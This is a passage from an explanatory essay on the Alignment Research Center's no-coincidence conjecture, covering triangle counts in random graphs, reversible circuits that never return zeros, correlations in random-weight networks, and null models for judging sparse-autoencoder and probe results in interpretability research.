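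That vector is the advice, and with only n entries it easily fits within the length limit. The verifier multiplies it by the table, which takes one pass through the links and a small correction for p, and accepts the graph if the stretch is too large. The chance that a random graph has such a vector falls quickly toward zero as n grows. For ordinary random graphs, *Concentration of the spectral norm of Erdős-Rényi random graphs* (2018) gives an explicit bound: the stretch exceeds 172√(np) with probability at most e^(−np/8). The constant 172 is loose, but n^ε exceeds any constant once n is large enough.

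For example, we can divide each group of 10,000 points into 100 blocks of 100, and link every point to all the points in the matching block of each of the other groups and to nothing else. Each point then has exactly 100 links to each of the other groups, so counting links reveals nothing unusual. But the graph has 100 × 100³ = 100 million triangles, a hundred times the average. A vector with a 1 for each point in one block and a 0 for every other point reveals the block structure, because the table stretches it by a factor of 99.5.

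However, the verifier can also accept a graph that has no extra triangles. Suppose only the links between the first two groups follow the block pattern and the rest are random. The same vector stretches just as far, so the verifier accepts the graph, although it has only about a million triangles. The proposition allows this because random graphs almost never contain such blocks. The advice has to identify structure that *could* produce too many triangles, but it doesn't have to prove that the graph has too many.

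### What a random graph with too many triangles looks like

ARC's proposition covers every graph with a large enough excess of triangles, even contrived ones. Mathematicians also study what a random graph usually looks like when it happens to have too many triangles, which they call the upper tail problem. They mostly consider graphs with a single group of n points, where any two points have a link with probability p.

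Harel, Mousset and Samotij (2019), in *Upper tails via high moments and entropic stability*, solved the problem for a wide range of densities, including p of order n^-0.5. They showed that if a random graph has at least 1 + δ times the average number of triangles, for a fixed δ, then as n grows it almost certainly contains a near-clique (a set of points in which nearly every pair is linked), a hub (one or more points linked to a large share of the graph), or both.

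Which of these is more likely depends mainly on how many links it needs. With n = 10,000 and p = 0.01, the average is about 167,000 triangles. A clique of 100 points, with about 5,000 links, is enough to double that. Quadrupling it takes either a clique of about 144 points, with 10,400 links, or a single point linked to all 9,999 others, so the hub now needs slightly fewer links.

The proof shows why other explanations hardly matter. A graph with too many triangles almost always contains a fairly small set of links whose presence alone raises the expected number of triangles by nearly the required amount. Removing the links that contribute too little leaves a core. A particular core with m links is present with probability p^m, but the chance that some core appears also depends on how many cores are possible. Every link in a core must involve points with unusually many links, which keeps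 the number of possible cores too small to change the probability much. The smallest cores therefore account for most of the probability.

Structure of this kind makes a large excess of triangles far more likely than the bell curve suggests. In the earlier example with three groups of 10,000 points, the bell curve put the surprise of 42 million triangles at 305 million bits. If we choose 345 points from each group and link them all across the groups, we get 41 million triangles from about 357,000 links. With p = 0.01, the probability that all these links are present is about 2^-2,400,000. The true surprise is therefore no more than about 2.4 million bits, less than 1% of the original figure. Even though the links are independent under the null model, the bell curve is a very poor approximation to the distribution of triangle counts this far from the average.

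When the triangle count is closer to the average, the bell curve approximates its probability well, and an excess may have no structure behind it. *Moderate deviations of triangle counts in sparse Erdős-Rényi random graphs* (Alvarado, Gonçalves de Oliveira and Griffiths, 2023) compares four possible causes of an excess: chance, a star (one point with unusually many links), a hub and a clique. At the lowest densities it covers, just above n^-0.5, chance is the most likely cause of excesses up to roughly n^0.375 standard deviations, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a clique is the most likely cause of larger ones.

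An excess of n^0.3 standard deviations has a probability of roughly e^(−n^0.6/2), which becomes tiny as n grows. Yet a typical random graph with this excess has no clique or hub that explains it, only slightly more triangles (and perhaps slightly more links) throughout. An excess signals structure when a compact structure large enough to produce it is more likely to arise by chance than the same excess spread across the graph.

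The null model also affects which structures are possible. Basak and Karmakar (2026), in *Upper tail large deviations of regular subgraph counts*, studied random graphs in which every point has exactly d links. Such a graph has no hubs, and its cliques have at most d + 1 points. If it has four and a half times the average number of triangles, the excess typically comes from three near-cliques of about d points each and a fourth of about 0.8d. These somewhat resemble a few of the blocks in the earlier example, and the rest of the graph is still random.

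Removing a few links can't halve the number of triangles the way adding a small clique can double it, because the triangles are spread across the whole graph. When p is of order n^-0.5, a graph with half the average number of triangles has a surprise of order n^1.5 bits, compared with only about n log n for a graph with twice the average. Alvarado and colleagues note that it is also harder to talk about "causes" when triangles are missing.

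Even a large excess of triangles need not be concentrated in one part of the graph. *Bipodal optimizers in the upper-tail variational problem for regular subgraph densities* (2026) describes two possibilities for dense random graphs. Either the links are clustered, or the graph looks like an ordinary random graph with a higher density of links.

At ARC's threshold, the estimates of Alvarado and colleagues imply that a clique is the most likely cause of the extra triangles. The points in such a clique have far too many links, so the verifier could usually recognise it without advice. The verifier needs advice for exceptions such as the graph made of blocks. Random sampling would essentially never produce such a graph, but a search that rewarded triangles and penalised unusual numbers of links could easily find one.

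### Why ARC moved on

ARC considers the triangle result a helpful exercise but says it is true "for a relatively uninteresting reason". Every graph with enough triangles has either an unusual number of links somewhere or a vector that its adjacency matrix stretches too far, so two simple tests cover every case.

A verifier with access to random numbers hardly needs the advice to find the structure. It could start with a random vector and multiply it repeatedly by the table and its transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped), which favours the directions the table stretches most. Because the stretch is too large by a factor of about n^ε, the number of passes needed depends on ε but not on n.

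Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with any fixed number of sides, k. The points form a ring of k groups, with links only between neighbouring groups, and a polygon visits each group once. The number of polygons is again a sum over products of tables, now with k tables, so ARC's hint for the proof is to write the count in that form.

They also extended the no-coincidence principle to permanents. We get the permanent of a table by choosing one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiplying the chosen entries, and adding up the products for every possible choice. Computing it exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. So a quantity can be very hard to compute even though its extreme values are easy to explain.

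ARC concluded that neither setting was rich enough to test the general principle, and turned to reversible circuits, which can have a much wider variety of structure.

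## Reversible circuits that never return zeros

A logic circuit carries bits on wires through gates, which each compute outputs from a few inputs. A gate is reversible if its outputs always determine its inputs. Three wires can carry eight patterns of bits, from 000 to 111, and a reversible gate on three wires rearranges those patterns so that no two inputs give the same output. There are 8! = 40,320 such gates. A circuit made only of reversible gates is also reversible, so it rearranges all its possible inputs, and running it backwards recovers the input from the output.

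The conjecture that the Alignment Research Center settled on concerns reversible circuits with 3n wires. Such a circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. ARC's researchers formulated the conjecture in 2023, and Eric Neyman published it in February 2025 as the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It claims that there is a verifier for which both of these statements hold:

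- For every circuit that has P, some advice string makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes the verifier accept.

The verifier's running time and the length of the advice must both be polynomial in the circuit's size, meaning that neither exceeds some fixed power of it. ARC suspects that advice only slightly longer than a description of the circuit would be enough.

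ARC's random circuits have n² layers. Each layer randomly divides the 3n wires into n groups of three and applies to each group a gate chosen at random from the 40,320 reversible three-bit gates. ARC doubts that the exact construction matters much, as long as the circuit is deep enough to mix its inputs well.

A polynomial limit is already hard to meet here, unlike in the triangle problem. The obvious way to check P is to run the circuit on all 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, about four billion when n is 16.

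### How often chance would produce P

ARC's null model replaces the circuit with a uniformly random permutation, that is, a random rearrangement of all the possible inputs.

With n = 5, the circuit has 15 wires. Inputs that end in five zeros have ten free bits, so there are 1,024 of them. Each has a 1-in-32 chance of producing an output that ends in five zeros, so on average 32 will. If we treat the inputs as independent, the probability that none does is (31/32)^1,024, or about 8 × 10^-15. They are not quite independent, because a permutation never produces the same output twice, and correcting for this lowers the probability to about 4.5 × 10^-15. The two probabilities correspond to about 47 and 48 bits of surprise.

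For general n, the estimate is

(1 − 2^-n)^(2^2n) ≈ e^(−2^n).

Increasing n by one squares this probability, so it shrinks extraordinarily fast.

For n = 16, the estimate is e^-65,536, or about 2^-94,500, but this cannot be the true share of circuits with P. A circuit that flips every bit has P by design, because it turns n zeros at the end into n ones. ARC's recipe can produce about 2^92,700 different circuits at this size, counting both the wiring and the choice of gates. Even if only one of them had P, the share would be about 2^-92,700, far above the estimate.

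Far more circuits have P than the estimate implies. Suppose every gate either preserves or flips one of the last 16 wires, regardless of what the other wires carry, and the number of flips is odd. If that wire starts at 0, it always ends at 1, so the output can't end in 16 zeros. One gate in 35 acts on a given wire independently of the others in this way, and the wire passes through 256 gates. The probability that at least one of the 16 wires meets both conditions is about 2^-1,310, which exceeds the estimate by a factor of more than 2^93,000.

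The estimate is so far off because a circuit with a few thousand gates can compute only a minute fraction of all permutations, and simple permutations are heavily over-represented in that fraction. This failure is also the evidence for structure, because if we come across a 48-wire circuit with P, a cause such as a permanently flipped wire is vastly more likely than chance, just as too many triangles were far more likely to come from a small clique than from extra triangles scattered evenly.

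### So rare that no circuit should have it by luck

A comparison like this shows only that *most* circuits with P have structure, while the conjecture covers all of them. A few circuits that have P by chance would not threaten the conjecture, because the verifier could include a list of them. But it would be a serious problem if such circuits kept appearing at larger and larger n, since they would have no structure for the advice to describe.

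ARC therefore chose a property so improbable that no circuit at all should have it by luck. To see what this requires, we can multiply the number of circuits by the estimate, which gives the number of lucky circuits we should expect:

| n | Number of circuits | Chance estimate for each | Expected number of lucky circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2^2,423 | 2^-47 | 2^2,376 |
| 15 | 2^75,800 | 2^-47,300 | 2^28,500 |
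| 16 | 2^92,700 | 2^-94,500 | 2^-1,800 |
| 17 | 2^112,000 | 2^-189,100 | 2^-77,000 |

At n = 5, there are so many circuits that we should expect an enormous number to have P by chance, even though the probability for each is only 8 × 10^-15. From n = 16 onwards we should expect none, even when we add up the expected numbers for every larger n.

The standard is much stricter than asking whether a property would be surprising in one randomly chosen object. Someone who can search through 2^k objects can expect to find a coincidence with k bits of surprise, so those k bits need no explanation. With P, the surprise eventually exceeds the number of bits needed to write down the whole circuit, so no amount of searching among circuits can account for it.

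This calculation treats each circuit as an independent draw from all permutations, but circuits that differ in a single gate behave similarly, and many different circuits compute the same permutation. Even after we set aside the circuits with recognisable structure, the rest might have P more often than independent draws would. The conjecture requires that they don't, but nobody has shown this.

### Two versions that failed

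ARC's first version used ordinary rather than reversible circuits, with n input bits and one output bit, and the coincidence was that the circuit outputs 1 for every input. One problem was that deep random circuits tend to give the same output for every input anyway.

A better sampling method might have fixed that, but the version had another flaw. If random circuits behaved like random functions, a verifier could run the circuit on seven inputs and accept if all seven outputs were 1. A circuit that always outputs 1 would pass, and a random one would pass with probability 1/128, which satisfies the 99% requirement. This test would need no advice and would reveal nothing about the circuit's structure.

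The next version had 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that the output is never all zeros. Sampling no longer helps, because a random function outputs all zeros on only about one in 2^n inputs, so a polynomial number of trials would almost always fail to distinguish a circuit with the property from one without it. However, deep random circuits of this kind can still collapse to a constant output.

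Reversible circuits cannot collapse, because different inputs always give different outputs. ARC would want to revise this version of the conjecture too if someone found another sampling trick that made it trivial.

### Why 99% instead of 100%

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a fast algorithm can check, and in coNP if every "no" does. Deciding whether a circuit has P is in coNP, because a single input can prove that a circuit lacks P. Anyone can run the circuit on that input and see that both the input and the output end in zeros. It is much less clear what short certificate could prove that a circuit *does* have P.

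ARC shows that this problem is coNP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in coNP. For any ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, we can build a reversible circuit whose 3n wires form three blocks, x, y and z. This circuit always leaves x and y unchanged. It flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0 and leaves z unchanged if D(x) = 1.

If z starts as all zeros, it ends as all zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. The reversible circuit therefore has P exactly when D outputs 0 for every input. Deciding whether some input makes a circuit output 1 is one of the hardest problems in NP, so deciding whether none does is one of the hardest in coNP. A general method for recognising P would solve this coNP problem.

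If the verifier had to reject every circuit without P, its advice strings would be certificates for P, and the reduction would extend them to certificates for every other problem in coNP. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC, like most complexity theorists, believes is false.

Requiring only 99% makes the verifier's task far easier, because it can accept a circuit just for being unusual, without determining whether the circuit has P. For example, it could count how often each type of gate appears and accept any circuit with a very unusual mix. It would then accept the circuit that flips every bit in one layer and does nothing in the others, since that circuit contains only two types of gate.

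ARC has an example that shows how much the remaining 1% matters. Imagine a circuit that does nothing with its first n wires and has no visible structure in the other 2n. Among the inputs that end in n zeros, only the middle n bits now make a difference to the ending, so there are 2^n separate chances to produce n zeros instead of 2^2n. The probability that all of them fail is

(1 − 2^-n)^(2^n) ≈ 1/e,

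or about 37%. With n = 5, there are 32 separate chances of 1 in 32, and the probability is 36%. Noticing the idle wires has removed almost all the surprise. At n = 16 it falls from about 94,500 bits to 1.44.

The idle wires don't determine whether a particular circuit has P. The verifier must accept the 37% of these circuits that do, and there may be no quick way to distinguish them from the other 63%. A verifier that has to be right every time would need to tell the two groups apart. ARC's verifier can accept every circuit with this many idle wires, because such circuits are extremely rare among random ones.

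The advice is therefore closer to a heuristic argument than to a proof. ARC would see a working verifier as a step towards a formal theory of heuristic arguments.

### What people have proved about random circuits

ARC justifies its null model with another unproved conjecture, that deep enough random reversible circuits are pseudorandom permutations. A permutation is pseudorandom if no fast algorithm can distinguish it from a uniformly random one by trying inputs and looking at the outputs. The conjecture goes back to Gowers, who began the study of these circuits in 1996. In *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes*, Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba (2026) call the question "still wide open" and point out that a proof would show that P ≠ NP.

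Proven results concern a weaker property called approximate k-wise independence. A random circuit has this property if its outputs on any k different inputs are distributed almost like k different outputs picked uniformly at random. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) proves this for circuits whose gates act only on neighbouring wires. For a fixed k, the number of layers these circuits need is roughly proportional to the number of wires, or to its square root if the wires form a two-dimensional grid. ARC's circuits place their gates at random, which is closer to the setting of *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024). In that setting, for a fixed k and a fixed accuracy, the number of *gates* needed is only slightly more than proportional to the number of wires.

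Pairwise independence is enough to show that P is rare. The number of inputs ending in n zeros whose outputs also end in n zeros is 2^n on average. If pairs of outputs are nearly independent, the variance of this count is also at most about 2^n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the count is zero is at most the variance divided by the square of the average, which is about 2^-n. When n is 16, at most about one in 65,000 circuits that mix this well has P. The verifier has to accept every circuit with P, so the conjecture would fail if more than 1% of random circuits had it.

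That bound of 2^-16 is far larger than the estimate of 2^-94,500, and the results on independence cannot bring it down to the estimate. The estimate treats all 2^2n outputs as jointly independent, but Gay and colleagues note that even independence among a superpolynomial number of outputs would require circuits of superpolynomial size.

Gay and colleagues cite a 2004 conjecture that permutations composed of simple local steps are pseudorandom if they are very close to 4-wise independent. Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro (2025) disproved it with a counterexample, and their method works for k-wise independence with any fixed k. They designed their permutation to fail, so it does not show that ordinary random circuits fail too. But it does mean that passing tests of k-wise independence is weaker evidence of pseudorandomness than people had thought.

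Even full pseudorandomness would describe only typical circuits, but the conjecture is about the rare ones with P. A distribution can pass every fast test for randomness and still contain a few circuits with arbitrary behavior.

The choice of gates can also invalidate the null model. A commenter on ARC's post gave the example of the Toffoli gate, which flips its third bit if the first two are both 1 and otherwise does nothing. It leaves 000 unchanged, so a circuit made only of Toffoli gates always maps all zeros to all zeros. No such circuit has P, so a verifier that rejects everything would make the conjecture trivially true.

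ARC's recipe avoids this because seven-eighths of its 40,320 gates send 000 to a different output. Gay and colleagues avoid it too. Their results hold even when each gate can only flip one bit depending on the other two, but the gates can use any of the 16 possible rules for when to flip, and half of those rules flip the bit when the other two are both 0.

### Small circuits and scrambled circuits

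Another commenter asked why we should expect a short explanation for a circuit drawn at random from all n-layer circuits with P. ARC replied that it had experimented with small circuits generated this way, and that the structure responsible for P was obvious from looking at them. It acknowledged that larger circuits might be different.

I would expect this result whether or not the conjecture is true, at least if the experiments used layers like those in ARC's recipe.

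With n = 5 and five layers, about one circuit in 21 million has a permanently flipped wire among its last five, while the chance estimate is below one in 100 trillion. In circuits this shallow, simple structure must usually be the cause. With the full 25 layers, permanently flipped wires are far rarer than the chance estimate, and by the calculation in the table, a huge number of circuits should have the property by chance. Experiments at that size could not test the conjecture either, because it concerns what happens as n grows.

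Cryptography suggests a way to hide structure in large circuits. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) reports that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, which means scrambling a program so thoroughly that no fast algorithm can learn anything from its code except what the program does to its inputs. Someone could take a circuit that obviously has P and scramble it until it was no longer visible why it has P.

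That would not refute the conjecture, which requires only that suitable advice exists, not that anyone can find it. The advice could contain the original circuit and the random choices made during the scrambling. The verifier would repeat the scrambling, check that the result matched the scrambled circuit, and look at the original. Finding the advice from the scrambled circuit alone could still be hopeless. ARC has the same worry about neural networks and plans to watch the training process and record structure as it appears.

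In the same post, a personal account, one of ARC's researchers admits that ARC does not yet fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type". The researcher thinks finding good examples in simple models of computation would be a huge win, and continued failure to find them would be a huge red flag.

### De Bona's amplification argument

In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, De Bona examines whether the verifier's 1% error rate could be made much smaller. He starts with a verifier that satisfies the conjecture and tries to catch the circuits it wrongly accepts, meaning those that lack P but have advice that makes the verifier accept them.

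Deciding whether a circuit C is one of these mistakes is an NP problem, because the misleading advice and an input showing that C lacks P are enough to verify a mistake. Recognising circuits without P is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm can convert C into a second circuit, f(C), that lacks P exactly when C is a mistake. De Bona's stricter verifier takes advice about both circuits and accepts C only if the original verifier accepts both.

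If C has P, it is not a mistake, so f(C) also has P and both circuits pass. If C is a mistake, f(C) lacks P, and the stricter verifier is also wrong about C only if the original verifier is wrong about f(C).

De Bona needs an extra assumption here, Reduction-Regularity. Under this assumption, there is a suitable translation f for which the original verifier correctly rejects f(C) for at least a fixed fraction δ of the mistakes. Each round then multiplies the error rate by at most 1 − δ. If δ were 10%, 88 rounds would reduce an error rate of 1% to below one in a million. The running time stays polynomial for any fixed error rate, but De Bona's bound on it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

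The assumption is open to doubt because f(C) is not a random circuit. ARC's own reduction, for example, never uses the block y, so every circuit it produces has n idle wires. A verifier that accepts all circuits with this feature, as in ARC's 1/e example, would accept every f(C), and the extra test would not catch any of them. De Bona recognises the general danger but argues that translating through other problems first would probably remove any such structure, and he finds the assumption quite reasonable. An ARC researcher replied that he did not currently see why the assumption should be true.

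De Bona is inclined to think the conjecture is false. He suggests that the stronger version should lower our confidence in the conjecture, though he isn't sure by how much. ARC is less troubled because it finds the stronger version plausible, as long as the running time is allowed to grow that quickly.

If the verifier's running time grew only in proportion to the number of amplification rounds, NP would equal coNP. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so a low enough error rate means no errors at all, and the verifier could reach that rate in polynomial time. ARC thinks it unlikely that anyone could derive NP = coNP from its conjecture by a fairly easy argument.

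### Why the conjecture is hard to settle

If NP equals coNP, there is a verifier that never makes a mistake, and the conjecture is true for a reason unrelated to coincidences. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP. It would also settle a famous open question in computer science by proving that P ≠ NP (where P is the class of problems with fast solutions, not ARC's property). This is because if every NP problem had a fast solution, swapping "yes" and "no" would give a fast solution to every coNP problem, and NP would equal coNP.

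A commenter pointed out a further obstacle to finding a counterexample, which would have to be an infinite family of circuits that have P but lack short advice. If someone exhibited such a family and proved that all its members have P, the proof could serve as the advice. ARC replied that this rules out only constructive refutations, because one could still show that every verifier fails on some circuit without identifying the circuit.

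ARC does not expect a proof of the conjecture. It thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. A proof would have to rule out that circuits keep satisfying P by chance, and ARC expects this to be impossible, even though such luck would be extremely improbable. ARC still considers it realistic to find a particular verifier that very likely works, even if nobody could ever prove that it does.

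The formal statement also doesn't require advice strings to describe structure in any natural sense, so a verifier could satisfy both requirements without explaining anything. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason. If a refutation did bear on explanations, ARC might stop believing that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction.

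By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a proof or a refutation, even though AI systems had settled many nearby questions. The theoretical computer science section of *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results from an internal OpenAI model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but nothing on this problem. On 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that another internal OpenAI model had refuted a different ARC conjecture. Under that conjecture, analysing how a random process works would always allow a strictly better estimate of its average output than running it on random samples.

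## Networks with random weights: choosing the right comparison

The chance estimate for reversible circuits treats a random circuit as a random permutation. The equivalent estimate for neural networks treats a random network as a random function, with each output set by an independent coin toss. This null model makes the estimate wrong by hundreds of bits for some of the most common kinds of network.

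The thousand varied yes-or-no questions all got the same answer, which has probability 2^-999 under the coin-toss model. In a network with random weights, the answers can be correlated because the same weights produce all of them. For example, the network might compute a number for each question and answer yes if it is positive. If these numbers follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, each number is the sum of two independent parts of the same typical size, one common to all the questions and one specific to each.

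All thousand numbers are positive only if the common part is greater than minus every specific part. The probability of this is the same as the probability that one particular number is the largest of 1,001 drawn from the same bell curve, which is 1/1,001. All thousand being negative is equally likely, so the probability of identical answers is 2/1,001, which is 9 bits of surprise, down from 999.

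### From one layer to the next

How correlated the outputs are depends heavily on the activation function, the simple function that each layer applies to its results. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that deep, very wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on inputs from a standard bell curve. ReLU, one of the most common activation functions, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its average is above zero and it fails this condition.

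In their set-up, every layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a table of random weights, with no biases. They scale all inputs to the same length, and they choose the spread of the weights so that the numbers neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer. For two different inputs, let k be the correlation between the numbers they produce at the same point in a layer, before the activation function, over all random draws of the weights. In a very wide network, the correlation one layer later depends only on k and the activation function σ:

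C(k) = (average of σ(z₁)σ(z₂)) / (average of σ(z)²)

Here z₁ and z₂ each follow a standard bell curve and have correlation k. Dunbar and Aaronson rewrite this as a power series,

C(k) = p₀ + p₁k + p₂k² + …

The coefficients are nonnegative and sum to 1. The constant term p₀ is the square of σ's average output, divided by the average of its squared output, so it is zero exactly when σ's average output is zero.

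For ReLU, the series begins 0.318 + 0.5k + 0.159k². If the correlation k starts at 0.5, these terms add up to 0.318 + 0.25 + 0.040. The remaining terms add about 0.001, so one layer raises the correlation to 0.61.

We can make ReLU average zero by subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.4, from every output. This removes the constant term and scales up the others so that they add up to 1 again. The correlation after one layer is now (0.609 − 0.318)/(1 − 0.318), or 0.43. Repeating the calculation sends the two versions in opposite directions:

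| Layers | Correlation with ReLU | Correlation with shifted ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The starting correlation eventually makes little difference. Two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one ReLU layer, because ReLU outputs are never negative, and 0.49 after two.

The proof follows from the shape of the graph of C. C(1) is always 1, since identical inputs stay identical, and the curve bends upwards between 0 and 1 unless the graph of σ is a straight line. If p₀ is zero, C(0) is also 0, so the curve lies below the line C(k) = k between these points, and every layer reduces any correlation strictly between 0 and 1. Negative correlations also move towards zero. Once the correlation is small, it shrinks by a nearly constant factor per layer, about 0.73 for shifted ReLU.

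If p₀ is positive, the correlation cannot settle at zero, because the next layer would raise it to p₀ again. With ReLU it rises to 1, while with some other activation functions it settles between 0 and 1.

The S-shaped function tanh is symmetric about zero, so it averages zero without any shift. Dunbar and Aaronson note that their result agrees with earlier findings that random ReLU networks favour simple functions and random tanh networks favour complex ones. This makes sense, because a function can't vary much if almost any two inputs give nearly the same output.

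The table also gives new probabilities for the thousand identical answers. If every pair of questions starts with a correlation of 0.5, about 28% of infinitely wide random networks with ten ReLU layers give the same answer to all thousand questions, which is less than 2 bits of surprise.

After ten layers of shifted ReLU, the surprise is about 91 bits, still far below 999, even though any two answers are almost independent. A correlation of 0.05 hardly affects one pair of answers, but a shared tendency in one direction affects all thousand at once. A null model that is accurate for pairs of outputs can therefore be badly wrong about a property that involves a thousand of them.

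### How wide the network must be

These correlations are exact only in the limit of infinite width. A network of width n has corrections of order 1/n. Dunbar and Aaronson use an approximation from a textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin that ignores terms of order 1/n², and they assume that these terms stay small as the network gets deeper.

Even then, the result needs very wide networks. Each extra layer shrinks the correlations by a constant factor, and the outputs are that close to independent only if the 1/n corrections are just as small. For most activation functions, the width therefore has to grow exponentially with the depth.

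Random reversible circuits still have an advantage over random networks, because the remaining dependence between outputs is exponentially small for circuits of polynomial size. In Dunbar and Aaronson's result for networks, it is only polynomially small. Their networks are also much simpler than modern language models, but they resemble those models more closely than circuits do.

### A no-coincidence conjecture for networks

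Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of ARC's circuit conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, width n and depth proportional to log n. A network has the rare property if none of the 2^n inputs with entries 1 or −1 makes every output negative. As before, for every network with the property, some advice must make the verifier accept, but for 99% of random networks, no advice may do so.

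Taken literally, however, this property isn't rare. Each input makes all n outputs negative with probability 2^-n, so on average one of the 2^n inputs does. If the outputs are close to independent, the probability that no input does this is about 37%, by the same calculation as for ARC's circuits with idle wires. A verifier that accepts every network with this property therefore cannot reject 99% of random networks.

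This looks like a slip in the statement rather than a problem with the idea, and it is easy to fix. If the property concerns only the first n/2 outputs, then on average 2^(n/2) inputs will make them all negative. The chance that no input does falls to about e^(−2^(n/2)), which is small enough to count as outrageous.

Dunbar and Aaronson describe themselves as "agnostic" about whether their no-coincidence conjecture is true. They think its truth would be evidence that rare behaviour comes with detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

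### Readable features in untrained language models

People who look for structure in language models face the same choice of null model. Most language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Many layers then update these lists.

To find out what the lists represent, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds each list from a small number of active components called latents. Many latents are active on something recognisable, such as DNA sequences or legal terminology, but this does not by itself show that the model learned these concepts in training.

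Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this inference on the Pythia family of transformers, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
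- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random embedding every time a token appeared

For each of 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation of when the latent was active. The model then used the explanation to judge whether examples of text had the right tokens marked. The explanation got a high score if these judgments were accurate.

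In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The randomised versions did relatively poorly in the smallest models. Other standard measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the lists, were broadly similar for trained and random weights. So a high score is not rare in a large transformer with random weights, and is weak evidence that training created the feature.

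The sampled latents suggest why. One latent from a randomised model was active on the token "Christian", both in "Christian leaders" and in the name Hans Christian Andersen. Another was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. A token has the same embedding wherever it appears, and random layers do not erase the differences between tokens, so an autoencoder can still tell them apart. The control removes this consistency, and the scores drop sharply.

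Heap and colleagues also used small artificial examples to explore how random layers might do this. If a list of numbers is a mixture of a few active components, multiplying it by random weights produces another mixture of the same components. Random networks may also make their inputs sparser. The experiments gave some support to both ideas, but they did not determine which matters more in transformers.

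Critics accepted the result but disputed its importance. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that the scores were similar because single-token latents are the easiest to explain, since the explanation only has to name the token. Another pointed out that Anthropic researchers had already tried random weights in 2023, on a one-layer transformer. They too found many single-token features but could not make much sense of the others, and concluded that training creates a richer structure than the text alone provides.

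Heap and colleagues' own data support the critics on this point. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, this spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not increase in the same way. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

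Heap and colleagues' result concerns the average explanation score, which is too crude to show how trained and random networks differ. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. Explanations that score well are common under the random-weights null model, but explanations that score well and also cover many different tokens seem to be much rarer.

Another possible test is whether a feature reappears when researchers repeat the search. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature from one autoencoder had a close match in about 75% of the others. Features that recurred in nearly every run had better explanation scores than unstable features, which almost never recurred. Removing the recurring features also harmed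 GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But some of the recurring features responded to a single word, so recurrence alone does not show that training GPT-2 created them.

A different null model randomises the autoencoder instead of the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or let them move only slightly from random starting points. On trained language models, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether a few latents can identify a concept, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72.

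Heap and colleagues' comparison tests what the language model learned, while this one tests what the autoencoder learned. Passing one would not make up for failing the other, because good features in the language model are no use if the autoencoder has not found them.

### Dead salmon

In a neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many methods for interpreting neural networks have the same flaw, because they produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

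The experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict information from a network's internal numbers. If a probe can predict from one layer's numbers whether a film review is positive, people often conclude that the layer represents sentiment. They usually compare the probe's accuracy with that of random guessing.

Méloux and colleagues used 1,000 film reviews to train probes on each layer of the language model BERT and of 100 copies with new random weights. The probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. The trained model's advantage tended to grow in later layers.

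A likely reason is that averaging a review's token vectors leaves a rough record of which words the review contains. Even if the vectors are random, a probe can learn from its own training labels that some of those words usually appear in bad reviews, so its success doesn't require BERT to have learned anything.

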